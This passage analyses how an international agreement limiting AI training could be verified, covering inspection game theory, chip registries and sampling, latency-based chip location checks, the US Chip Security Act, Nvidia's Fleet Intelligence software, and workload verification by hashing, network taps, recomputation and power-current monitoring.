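So far we have assumed that the operator cheats regardless of the risk. In practice, it would consider how likely a visit was, and the inspectors would consider whether a visit was worth the trouble. Game theorists call this an inspection game. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the operator's payoff and the second is the inspector's. The numbers are invented, and we assume that a visit during the run always exposes the run in time to stop it.

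| | Inspector visits | Inspector stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Operator complies | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| Operator cheats | −30, −1 | 10, −20 |

The operator gains 10 from a secret run that succeeds and loses 30 if it is caught. The inspector loses 1 for each visit and 20 for a missed violation.

If the inspector always visits, the operator complies and the visits are wasted. If the inspector then stops visiting, the operator cheats, which makes visiting worthwhile again. The only stable outcome is for the inspector to randomise its visits and the operator to randomise its compliance, each at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing its behaviour.

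- With a visit probability v, the operator expects 10(1 − v) − 30v from cheating. This is zero when v is 25%.
- With a cheating probability c, the inspector expects to lose 20c by staying away and 1 by visiting. These are equal when c is 5%.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching nearly every violation if a violator would expect to lose more than it gains. A 25% chance of a visit during a 41-day run requires only 2.6 visits a year, compared with 27 for a 95% chance. If inspectors had a one-in-five chance of recognising the breach at each visit, they would need about 13 visits a year for a 25% chance of catching it.

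If the penalty doubles to 60, the operator still cheats 5% of the time, because the inspector responds by visiting less. The inspector can prevent this by committing to a visit rate slightly above the 25% level, whatever it expects the operator to do, since the operator then does better by always complying. A treaty could make the commitment believable by fixing the inspection budget and drawing the dates by lot. Antarctic governments make no such commitment, and decide for themselves whether the next mission is worth the money.

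The number of visits needed to deter a secret run depends on the penalty. If the penalty is 10, the same as the prize, deterrence takes six visits a year. If an operator who is caught loses only the run, it has no reason not to try, however often the inspectors come. If a government thinks a secret run could give it a decisive lead, worth 1,000 on this scale, the original penalty of 30 deters it only at about 31 visits a year, assuming inspectors never miss anything.

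### Three inspections or seven

More visits would help with most of these problems, but governments have refused them before. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. Inspectors had to visit because seismologists could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity to spy.

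Suppose seismographs recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year and five of them were secret tests. Three random inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one test, and seven would have a 55% chance. The four extra visits would nearly double the chance, but they would also give inspectors four more opportunities to spy.

War on the Rocks argues that AI worsens the conflict between verification and secrecy. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips the facility has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. From this information, the monitor could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a leading developer organises its training.

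Even simple reports that the chips were within the rules might, as they accumulate, show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if a rival combines them with satellite images and hiring data. The rival can store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI. The tools that make cheating easier to detect therefore also make honest reports more revealing. If the parties share less to protect their secrets, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks.

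This convincingly explains why states might refuse to sign. It applies more to checks on what the chips compute than to a simple chip count, which reveals roughly what others can already estimate from satellite images and sales figures.

### Replies to the secrecy problem

Baker points out that nuclear powers accepted similar risks. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Inspected states escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment. He concludes that the secrecy problem would be manageable for AI if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. That is a large condition, because AI inspectors do not yet have a way to check a training run that is as harmless as counting missiles, which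 does not teach an inspector how to build one.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a proposal to send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. Nobody has to travel, so the check could come without warning. The auditor would learn only whether a chip is in use, which protects the content of the work, but a long record of busy and idle chips could still reveal a laboratory's schedule.

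Confidentiality rules are a less technical answer. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that operators could send their hardware lists to a central authority that keeps them private, as the IAEA does with states' declarations. She rates this as hard to achieve soon because no such authority exists. This arrangement would probably reassure companies worried about competitors more than governments worried about spies inside the authority. The chemical convention reduces the worry about spies by barring nationals of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team.

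War on the Rocks proposes its own answer, "filterability", in which the monitoring system would separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected side could check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. The article acknowledges that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. It also considers a weaker bargain than a limit on AI, in which each side would only declare its large runs in advance and accept some monitoring of them. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing, but a state that expected a decisive lead would have little reason to agree.

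Inspectors could also combine several weaker sources instead of relying on a single intrusive one. Krawec describes how the IAEA compares a state's reports with inspectors' observations, open sources and tips from other states. To go undetected, a false declaration has to fit all of them. This reduces the need for full access at any one site, though it also creates the kind of combined data behind the concerns raised in War on the Rocks.

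Baker would start with a limited system that leaves room for stronger checks later. Each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems replaced a weaker one, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Starting small would let governments find out how much the visits reveal before they open their most valuable facilities. In the meantime, they would have to accept a fairly high chance of missing a violation.

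## Checking the hardware: counting, identifying and locating chips

A limited system of the kind Baker recommends would probably start with a chip count. Scher and Thiergart conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that governments could start counting almost immediately, because it requires inspectors with a right of entry but no new technology. Each country would report where its AI chips are and keep a registry of them, and inspectors would check that a random sample of the chips were where the country had reported them.

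### Inspecting the example facility

Suppose the operator of the example facility has declared 70,000 chips in 20 halls and handed over a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors start by comparing the building's outside measurements with the rooms inside, and ask about any space the plan leaves out. Every rack needs a heavy power cable and coolant pipes, so they also follow the cables from the substation and the pipes from the cooling plant. If a pipe runs into a wall where the plan shows no room, they ask to see the other side.

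Next they count the 973 racks, about 49 per hall, which two people could do in a morning.

A rack may still contain fewer chips than declared, or older ones, so the inspectors open some racks and compare serial numbers with the list. A printed label is weak evidence because anyone can print one. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, also hold a secret cryptographic key. An inspector can send such a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the signature identifies the chip. This works as long as nobody has copied the key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys from the most capable states.

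The inspectors then compare the declared load with readings from the electricity meter and the cooling system. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the two readings should agree. To remove 100 megawatts of heat, cooling water that warms by 10°C has to flow at about 2.4 tonnes a second. If the readings show 110 megawatts when the declared chips should need 100, the difference could supply 7,000 undeclared chips. But 700 undeclared chips would add only one megawatt, which is easy to miss when the load varies with the computing work and the weather.

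Before leaving, the inspectors put seals on the racks and set up cameras. The next team can tell from a seal whether someone has opened a rack, although the seal can't prevent it. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras instead of relying on the operator's, and to point them at the chips to see whether anyone adds, removes or alters any. They also suggest joint monitoring of the gates, as at Votkinsk.

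Repairs would complicate the use of seals. If 1% of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to break about two seals a day. The agreement would need a repair routine, such as logging each replacement and keeping the broken chip for the inspectors. It would also have to specify what the cameras may show, since a clear view of the racks could reveal the network layout, which operators may cover under managed access.

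### How many chips to check

At one minute per chip, checking all 70,000 by hand would take almost 1,200 hours, so inspectors would check a sample. Suppose that a share f of the declared chips is missing or swapped for something else. A random check then finds a correct chip with probability 1 − f, and n checks in a row find only correct chips with probability (1 − f)^n. Hence:

chance of finding at least one missing or swapped chip = 1 − (1 − f)^n

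For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3 divided by f.

| Share missing or swapped | Number of chips | Checks for a 95% chance | Time those chips would need for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,000 | 29 | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 700 | About 300 | 11 years |
| 0.1% | 70 | About 3,000 | 113 years |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the total number of chips. Three hundred checks spread at random over all the declared chips in a country would detect a 1% shortfall as reliably as 300 checks at one site. An inspectorate should therefore sample from the whole registry as well as from single sites, because small shortfalls add up. The 700 chips missing from one facility would take 11 years to complete a large training run, but 1% of the chips at 210 such sites would be 147,000, enough for two more facilities of the same size.

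Inspectors should select chips individually, even though checking whole racks is quicker. If all 700 swapped chips were in about ten racks, checking every chip in four racks would take 288 checks but have only a 4% chance of including an affected rack. Selecting 300 chips individually would spread the checks across about 260 racks.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every swapped chip they check. If they recognised only one in five, they would need about 1,500 checks instead of 300 to detect a swap of 1% of the chips.

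Sampling cannot detect chips that the operator never declared. If the operator has 80,000 chips and has declared 70,000, every check will succeed, because the inspectors draw their sample from the declared list. The floor plan, rack count and power readings might reveal the other 10,000, but only if those chips are on the premises.

### Locating chips from a distance

A chip's signature can also show roughly where it is without a visit. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by a Washington think tank, set out the method in detail:

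1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip is therefore at most 150 kilometres from the server for each millisecond of round-trip time, because the signal covers the distance twice.

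Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. If a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of Singapore. That rules out the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, and the mainland, which is further still. The true distance is probably much shorter, because light is about a third slower in optical fibre and cables rarely run straight.

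A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a signal from a nearby chip. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is near a server than at finding a missing one. IAPS still prefers it to GPS, which is far more precise but much easier to fake.

Estimates of the precision of location checks differ. IAPS gives a range of 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the technique. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports American legislation on location checks, gives a median of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which estimates 20 miles at best. All but the coarsest of these would usually identify the right country, except near a border. Singapore and the Malaysian city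 of Johor Bahru, for example, are less than 20 miles apart.

The check can't show which of two neighbouring buildings a chip is in, who is renting it or what it computes. A chip that doesn't respond may be broken, switched off or stolen. The check also works only for chips that are online, and a defence ministry would probably refuse to connect its own.

The check would be less precise at sea, where a device like Panthalassa's Ocean 3 communicates only by satellite. If the satellite is 500 kilometres up, each message travels at least 1,000 kilometres from the server to the device, so the check could not narrow the device's position to a radius smaller than that. It would still expose a false position on the other side of the world, like the one the Akademik Karpinsky broadcast.

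IAPS estimates that a system for detecting smuggled chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers could provide good accuracy worldwide, and that Nvidia could add the feature through a firmware update. Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100 chips has succeeded.

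### American law and Nvidia's tool

By early December 2026, the United States was close to requiring some form of tracking for AI chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop smuggling to China. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42–0 in March 2026. On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one had not yet become law.

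The act doesn't necessarily require remote location checks. A draft from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed several alternatives:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips
- signed replies to a trusted server
- other methods that the Secretary of Commerce approves.

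*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the act's audits need only be "periodic", so they could come on dates the operator knows. Rehman has no legal background but quotes the committee's March text. Commerce would have a year after the act passed to impose the first requirements, and would have to make companies report any failure to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, including signs of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might take another three years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out reading the bill as a demand for kill switches or geofencing.

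In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

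Nvidia's later conduct supports him. On 30 November it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips to American auditors. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also plans to inspect chips at customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalties for refusing to cooperate (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*).

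A program on the customer's machines collects measurements signed by each chip. An Nvidia service compares them with expected values and reports a pass or a fail, daily or on request. The company's technical introduction does not explain how the software locates a chip. Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, relaying a Reuters report, says it infers the country from signed data and network delays. The signature check supports Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

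Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but no outsider has checked this figure. Even if it is right, it is probably a small part of the total, since companies had received the equivalent of 15 million H100s by late 2025. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement will start.

All these checks would be one-sided, since the American government would receive the evidence, an American company would produce it, and the Chip Security Act would not apply to chips that never leave the United States. For a treaty with China, both sides would need servers and software they trusted, and the checks would have to cover chips in the United States too. Rehman suggests that Commerce's records of exported chips could later help to verify a treaty, but the act would allow the department to keep such records, not require it to.

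### Looking for undeclared sites

The tools described so far deal with chips that someone has declared or sold openly. To find other chips, governments would have to search for the buildings, the electricity use, the missing chips or the people involved. How well each search works depends largely on the size of the cluster.

Satellites are good at finding sites as large as the example facility, which would use as much electricity as about 90,000 American homes. Infrared images can reveal the heat these sites give off. Distinguishing an AI site from an ordinary data centre or another industrial building is harder, though the cooling equipment can help. Scher and Thiergart think searching may work for data centres with more than 50,000 chips.

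They are much less hopeful about small clusters. Five thousand H100s need about six megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than ten megawatts of capacity. Grid records would therefore show many sites with similar demand. Small training runs need even less power. BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That averages 150 kilowatts, about as much as one and a half racks at the example facility use.

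Small clusters matter because developers are learning to train one model across many sites. Fourteen clusters of 5,000 chips each would have as many chips as the example facility. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by current standards, and it is uncertain how well the approach would work for the largest models. More efficient chips add to the problem. Scher and Thiergart cite a 1.6-fold improvement in energy efficiency each year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would need about 40% as much electricity after two years.

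For this reason they would rather track the chips than look for buildings. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could follow each chip from the plant to its data centre. The accounts would have to balance:

chips made = chips declared + chips scrapped + chips missing

A large number of missing chips would suggest that an undeclared site existed somewhere, whatever its size. But the accounts would need to be very accurate. If there were 15 million chips in the world and the accounts had a 1% error, 150,000 chips could be missing without anyone being sure of it, enough for two example facilities or 30 clusters of 5,000.

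Such accounts would be easier to keep for new chips than for those already sold, because nobody has kept a central record of the older ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The estimate is uncertain, and the group cited it while campaigning for the Chip Security Act, but even half that number would leave a serious gap in the accounts.

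Whistleblowers could report both large and small sites. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and suggest keeping track of the hundreds or thousands of experts who know how to build the most advanced models or chips. The chance of a report depends on how many people know about a project and how safe they feel reporting it. A small cluster may need only a few technicians, but an ambitious training run across several clusters would still need skilled engineers.

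The US Senate has passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected from chip smugglers and protect them from retaliation, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, though it still needed a vote in the House. Such rewards could work well against companies, because a single smuggling case can involve more than $100 million. They would work less well against a government's secret project, because there would be no fines to share and the government may treat the whistleblower as a traitor. An international programme would need its own money to pay informants and a safe country for them to live in.

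| Method | Cluster of 70,000 chips (100 MW) | Cluster of 5,000 chips (6 MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite and thermal images | Good at finding the site, less good at showing that it is for AI | Poor |
| Power records | Good, if the investigators can get them | Poor |
| Supply-chain accounts | Good for new chips, weak for those already sold | Weaker, because the loss may be within the margin of error |
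| Whistleblowers | Fairly good, because many people would know | Uncertain, because few people may know |

An inspectorate would probably need all of these methods. An image of an ordinary warehouse means little by itself, but it means more if the warehouse's electricity use has recently tripled and a shipment of chips has gone missing nearby.

### How ready the tools are

Two surveys rate how ready these tools are. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long each would take to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sorts 20 mechanisms into four groups: deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no basic research), needing research and development, and speculative.

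| Mechanism | Scher and Thiergart | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Less than 1 year | Deployable now |
| Chip registry | Less than 1 year | Near-term |
| Location checks by travel time | 2–4 years | Near-term in software, research needed for tamper-resistant hardware |

The surveys agree that inspectors could start visiting sites now, but visits that could defeat a determined cheat would be harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal for four levels of AI auditing. The highest includes short-notice visits, continuous monitoring and taking sample chips apart to test them, and its proposers do not consider it feasible yet.

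The disagreement over registries is smaller than it looks. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government could set up a database and order companies to fill it in within months, though they expect trouble finding the millions of chips already in use. Verifying that each entry matched a real chip would take longer.

The disagreement about location checks is more serious and comes mainly from different assumptions about who might cheat. IAPS assumes the cheaters are smugglers and thinks most of them would not even try to fake a location. Scher and Thiergart assume the cheater is a powerful state that physically holds the chips and may spend billions of dollars on cheating. They therefore want chips that protect their keys better, which would take at least two years to develop. Nvidia's software has since shown that location checks can run on many chips whose owners cooperate, but not that the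 checks would withstand an attack by a government.

The surveys also set different standards for success. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement together to make cheating at least a hundred times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take a hundred times as long, though they think weaker measures could still help in combination. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* requires only that hardware show signs of tampering, since nuclear inspectors also rely on detecting interference rather than preventing it. This seems the more realistic standard for a chip count, where inspectors can respond to a broken seal before many chips have been removed. It is riskier where one successful breach could expose a key, because no later reply from that chip could be trusted.

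Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to protect existing chips sooner. Engineers would put each chip, or a whole server, in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor that answers the location checks. The box would destroy the chip if someone forced it open. Scher and Thiergart estimate that development would take one to two years, and that producing and fitting the boxes would take another year. Both sides would have to trust the design, and someone would first have to find the chips and get access to them.

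## Checking what the hardware is used for

Inspectors who had found all 70,000 chips at the example facility would still not know whether the chips were training a forbidden model, training a permitted one or answering customers' questions. Without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is doing, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University.

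Workload verification tries to establish what the chips have computed without exposing the code and the model, which are the secrets the operator most wants to keep. It also tries to avoid a weakness of asking to read them, which is that the operator could show inspectors a different program from the one that ran.

### From a sealed record to a spot check

The operator first makes a record it cannot later change undetected. While the chips work, it stores which programs they ran, on which data and with what results, and gives the inspectors a cryptographic hash of each entry. A hash is a short string computed from the data. Anyone with the same data can compute it again, but nobody can realistically recover the data from the string or find other data that give the same string. When the operator later shows the inspectors an entry, they can use the hash to check that the entry is unchanged,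 but not that it was true. The hash itself reveals almost nothing beyond the time the entry was made.

The inspectors also need evidence that the operator doesn't control. They can attach network taps, which copy and hash the traffic between groups of chips, or between the building and the outside world. If the operator's record matches these hashes, it matches the data that passed through the cables, but only if the inspectors have tapped every cable and the data has no other way out. The operator has to be sure that the taps send out only hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a passive optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the inspectors receive.

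Next, the inspectors pick entries at random. The operator sends the data behind them to a separate cluster of chips, which checks the data against the hashes and repeats the computation. If the results match, the declared work did produce the declared result. This step is the riskiest because the model, its code and its training data all have to enter the cluster. Both sides must be confident that nothing leaves it except an agreed answer, such as "match" or "no match".

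A mismatch may come from cheating, a faulty chip or a software bug. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a draft design published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes that both sides agree beforehand on an investigation that discloses a little more at each stage, until they can attribute the mismatch to error or malice. Even an innocent operator would lose some secrecy at each stage.

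Recomputation cannot show that the chips did no undeclared work. To check that, inspectors have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done. Suppose the declared work at the example facility amounts to 35% utilisation, but the chips could have reached 40%. The unaccounted-for eighth of the possible work would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations in about 330 days. Inspectors therefore need a good estimate of the highest utilisation possible for each kind of work. Baker and colleagues list making such estimates as an open research problem.

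### Spot checks on the 41-day run

Suppose the operator saves a copy of its model every hour and commits to each copy with a hash. A run of 10^26 operations then consists of 992 one-hour segments of about 10^23 operations each. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the parameters in all these copies would take up about 800 terabytes, and the other data needed to resume training several times more.

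The inspectors pick one of the hours at random. A trusted cluster starts from the copy saved at the beginning of that hour, repeats the work and compares the result with the copy saved at the end. A cluster of 720 chips, about 1% as many as the facility has, would need about 97 hours to repeat one hour of the facility's work.

If the operator has declared only permitted work but spent a share f of the hours on a forbidden run, the entries for those hours are false. As with missing chips, n random checks have a 1 − (1 − f)^n chance of finding at least one false entry.

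A smaller f makes each check less likely to hit a false entry, but it also lengthens the forbidden run, which takes 41 ÷ f days. If the inspectors keep rechecking three hours in every 41 days, the two effects nearly cancel out.

| Share of hours spent on the forbidden run | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Checks in that time | Chance of detection by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 days | 3 | 100% |
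| 50% | 83 days | 6 | 98% |
| 10% | 413 days | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 11 years | 300 | 95% |

The inspectors would therefore have to repeat only about 0.3% of the work, and the operator would gain little by spreading the forbidden run thinly. Three checks in 41 days is about the same rate as the 27 surprise visits a year needed for a 95% chance of arriving during the run. The operator can pause a run when it sees inspectors coming, but this does not affect checks on hours that have already passed.

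This assumes that the cluster detects every false entry. If it detected only one in five, the inspectors would need about 15 checks in 41 days. Baker and colleagues think researchers still have to develop tests to detect records designed to pass a partial recomputation.

### Why honest results may not match

Two honest training runs that follow the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters, and both are valid. *SciCheck* (2026), a proposed framework for checking training, concludes that a finished run has no single correct result to compare with. A short segment of a run does have a single correct result if the operator has committed to the starting copy of the model and the order of the data, but a rerun of that segment may still not match exactly.

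Repeating the same training run can give slightly different results because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, rounds this to 1,000, and ends with 1,000 after adding the other 4. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits than this, but they split long sums among themselves and may not always add the parts in the same order. The resulting small differences can grow over an hour of training.

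The inspectors could accept results that nearly match. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a protocol for customers who rent AI services, uses exact hashes to show that the record is unaltered and a numerical tolerance to check the computation. But information can be hidden in the differences that a tolerance allows. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days through the variation that inspectors would have to tolerate in its answers. On the same assumptions, the example facility could leak an 810-gigabyte model in a little over five days.

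The other option is to remove the variation. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports training a language model with every operation reproducible to the last bit, so anyone can rerun any step, even on consumer hardware. However, the core matrix multiplications ran several times slower than in a standard setup, and few operators would let a 41-day run stretch to several months.

Inspectors might avoid much of that overhead by using the same type of chip as the operator. Cankaya and colleagues say that inference is already reproducible bit for bit in many fast systems if the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which claims to have achieved this in a large commercial model with little loss of speed. Training is harder to reproduce because a single unrepeatable component in the software can prevent an exact match. Exact recomputation will therefore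 probably be practical for inference first.

### Designs for rivals who distrust each other's machines

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Each would ideally be able to verify compliance by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chips log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis | States may distrust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
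| Network taps | Jointly vetted devices compare the traffic between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total activity, and secure chips recompute samples | Probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
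| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depends on how well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence themselves | Other countries find the evidence hard to check |

A violation with an even chance of getting past each of three independent layers would get past all three one time in eight. But the layers are not completely independent. The taps and the sensors may both rely on trusted clusters for analysis, so a flaw in those clusters could weaken both layers. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around the technical layers until there is much more research. The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

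In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues consider evidence from people too unreliable to support an agreement by itself, so they give it a smaller role. They would rely mainly on simple monitoring hardware in every data centre that an agreement covers, and on a neutral data centre, run jointly by the parties, that would check the operator's data without letting either side read them.

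The commitments could come from the AI chips, through a feature called confidential computing. The chip runs a program in an isolated area that even the machine's owner cannot read, and signs a statement identifying the program. Nvidia's H100 has this feature, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that it did not yet work for jobs spread over several GPUs. Both sides would also have to trust the manufacturer. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so Beijing would have to place a lot of trust in an American company.

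For that reason they also describe a version that relies on network hardware. These devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could make them together in an older factory. Similar equipment is already in use, for example at the German stock exchange, where taps record and time-stamp automated trades (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*).

Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid relying on a processor that both sides trust. Each side would bring its own devices and use optical splitters to watch what the other's devices send. To generate a random number, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the system combines the two, so neither can choose the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* extends this approach to recomputation and puts the checking cluster inside the operator's facility.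 A government would probably find it easier to let foreign equipment in under guard than to send its best model to a neutral country, but many states could share a neutral site.

Scher and Thiergart consider a simpler measure for facilities that only serve customers. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry text answers, but not the constant exchange of updates that training across many groups needs. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see any code. The limit would also block permitted training, so it would not suit a site that both serves customers and trains models.

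### What researchers have tested

Published experiments test single parts of the procedure, mostly on a small scale. None appears to cover all of it, from commitment to recomputation, at a working AI data centre.

The most detailed of them concerns electric current. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. The language model on the chip had 168 million parameters; Llama 3.1 405B has about 2,400 times as many. Kimpson gave the detection software only recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar.

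On the test day, the chip alternated between declared inference and hidden training, in episodes lasting five seconds to four minutes. The software detected all 188 complete episodes, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Kimpson did not test the software against an operator who studies it and adapts.

The method depends on a good recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the recording, the alarm was on almost all the time that the chip idled, so inspectors would at least have noticed a problem. When the recording contained some training, the software could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. Inspectors would therefore need to know what the chip is doing while they make the recording, which is what they are trying to find out. They could supervise a short session more closely than months of normal work,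 which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

Earlier tests used software that had learned from labelled examples of training. Kimpson reports that Gargiulo and Kulp identified training with 97% accuracy on types of model new to their software, and that Rahman and Tajdari reached 98% across nine types of GPU. Detection fell to between 43% and 88% when training was disguised in some ways that were new to the software. Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection back to at least 98% with a second test.

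False alarms could become a serious problem at full scale. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is very good for a single chip, but at that rate the 70,000 chips at the example facility would produce about 8,000 an hour. The inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for patterns across many chips. A large training run should produce such patterns because it keeps thousands of chips working in step, but this needs to be tested on a real cluster.

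Network taps have had less testing. Cankaya and colleagues say their design still needs empirical validation. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, over 2,500 times as much. They point out that others have built devices that do similar tasks at full speed.

Researchers began to coordinate this work in early 2026, when about 40 people met in Berkeley and largely agreed on a minimum design, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a participant's report. The operator would declare its work, and inspectors would check it with devices added to existing data centres and a cluster that lets very little data out. The participants were still planning small demonstrations. They also found that China had essentially no researchers working on AI verification for treaties. This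 is a problem because the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a system that only foreigners had designed and tested for weaknesses.

In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a second workshop, held next to a computer security conference. The organisers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), reports that a Harvard researcher presented a prototype for recomputing a model's answers despite numerical differences, and that many of the approaches discussed were not ready for use at scale.

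### Limits that better instruments would not remove

Even with an accurate record of every chip, inspectors who looked at each site separately could miss a large training run. If 14 clusters of 5,000 chips shared a run of 10^26 operations, each would do about 7 × 10^24, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train this way with little loss of efficiency, and conclude that an agreement would have to cover small data centres too. Inspectors would have to add up the work of all the sites and check that the data leaving one monitored site match the data arriving at another. Training produces far more traffic than serving customers does, so recording all of it would be expensive.

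The distinction between training and inference is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the successful ones more likely. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which are inference. Developers can also use one model's answers as training data for another. A sensor that correctly reports inference would not show whether the answers go to customers or into the next model. Network records could help, because they show where the answers go. Scher and Thiergart accept that future agreements may have to cover inference and improvements made after the main training run.

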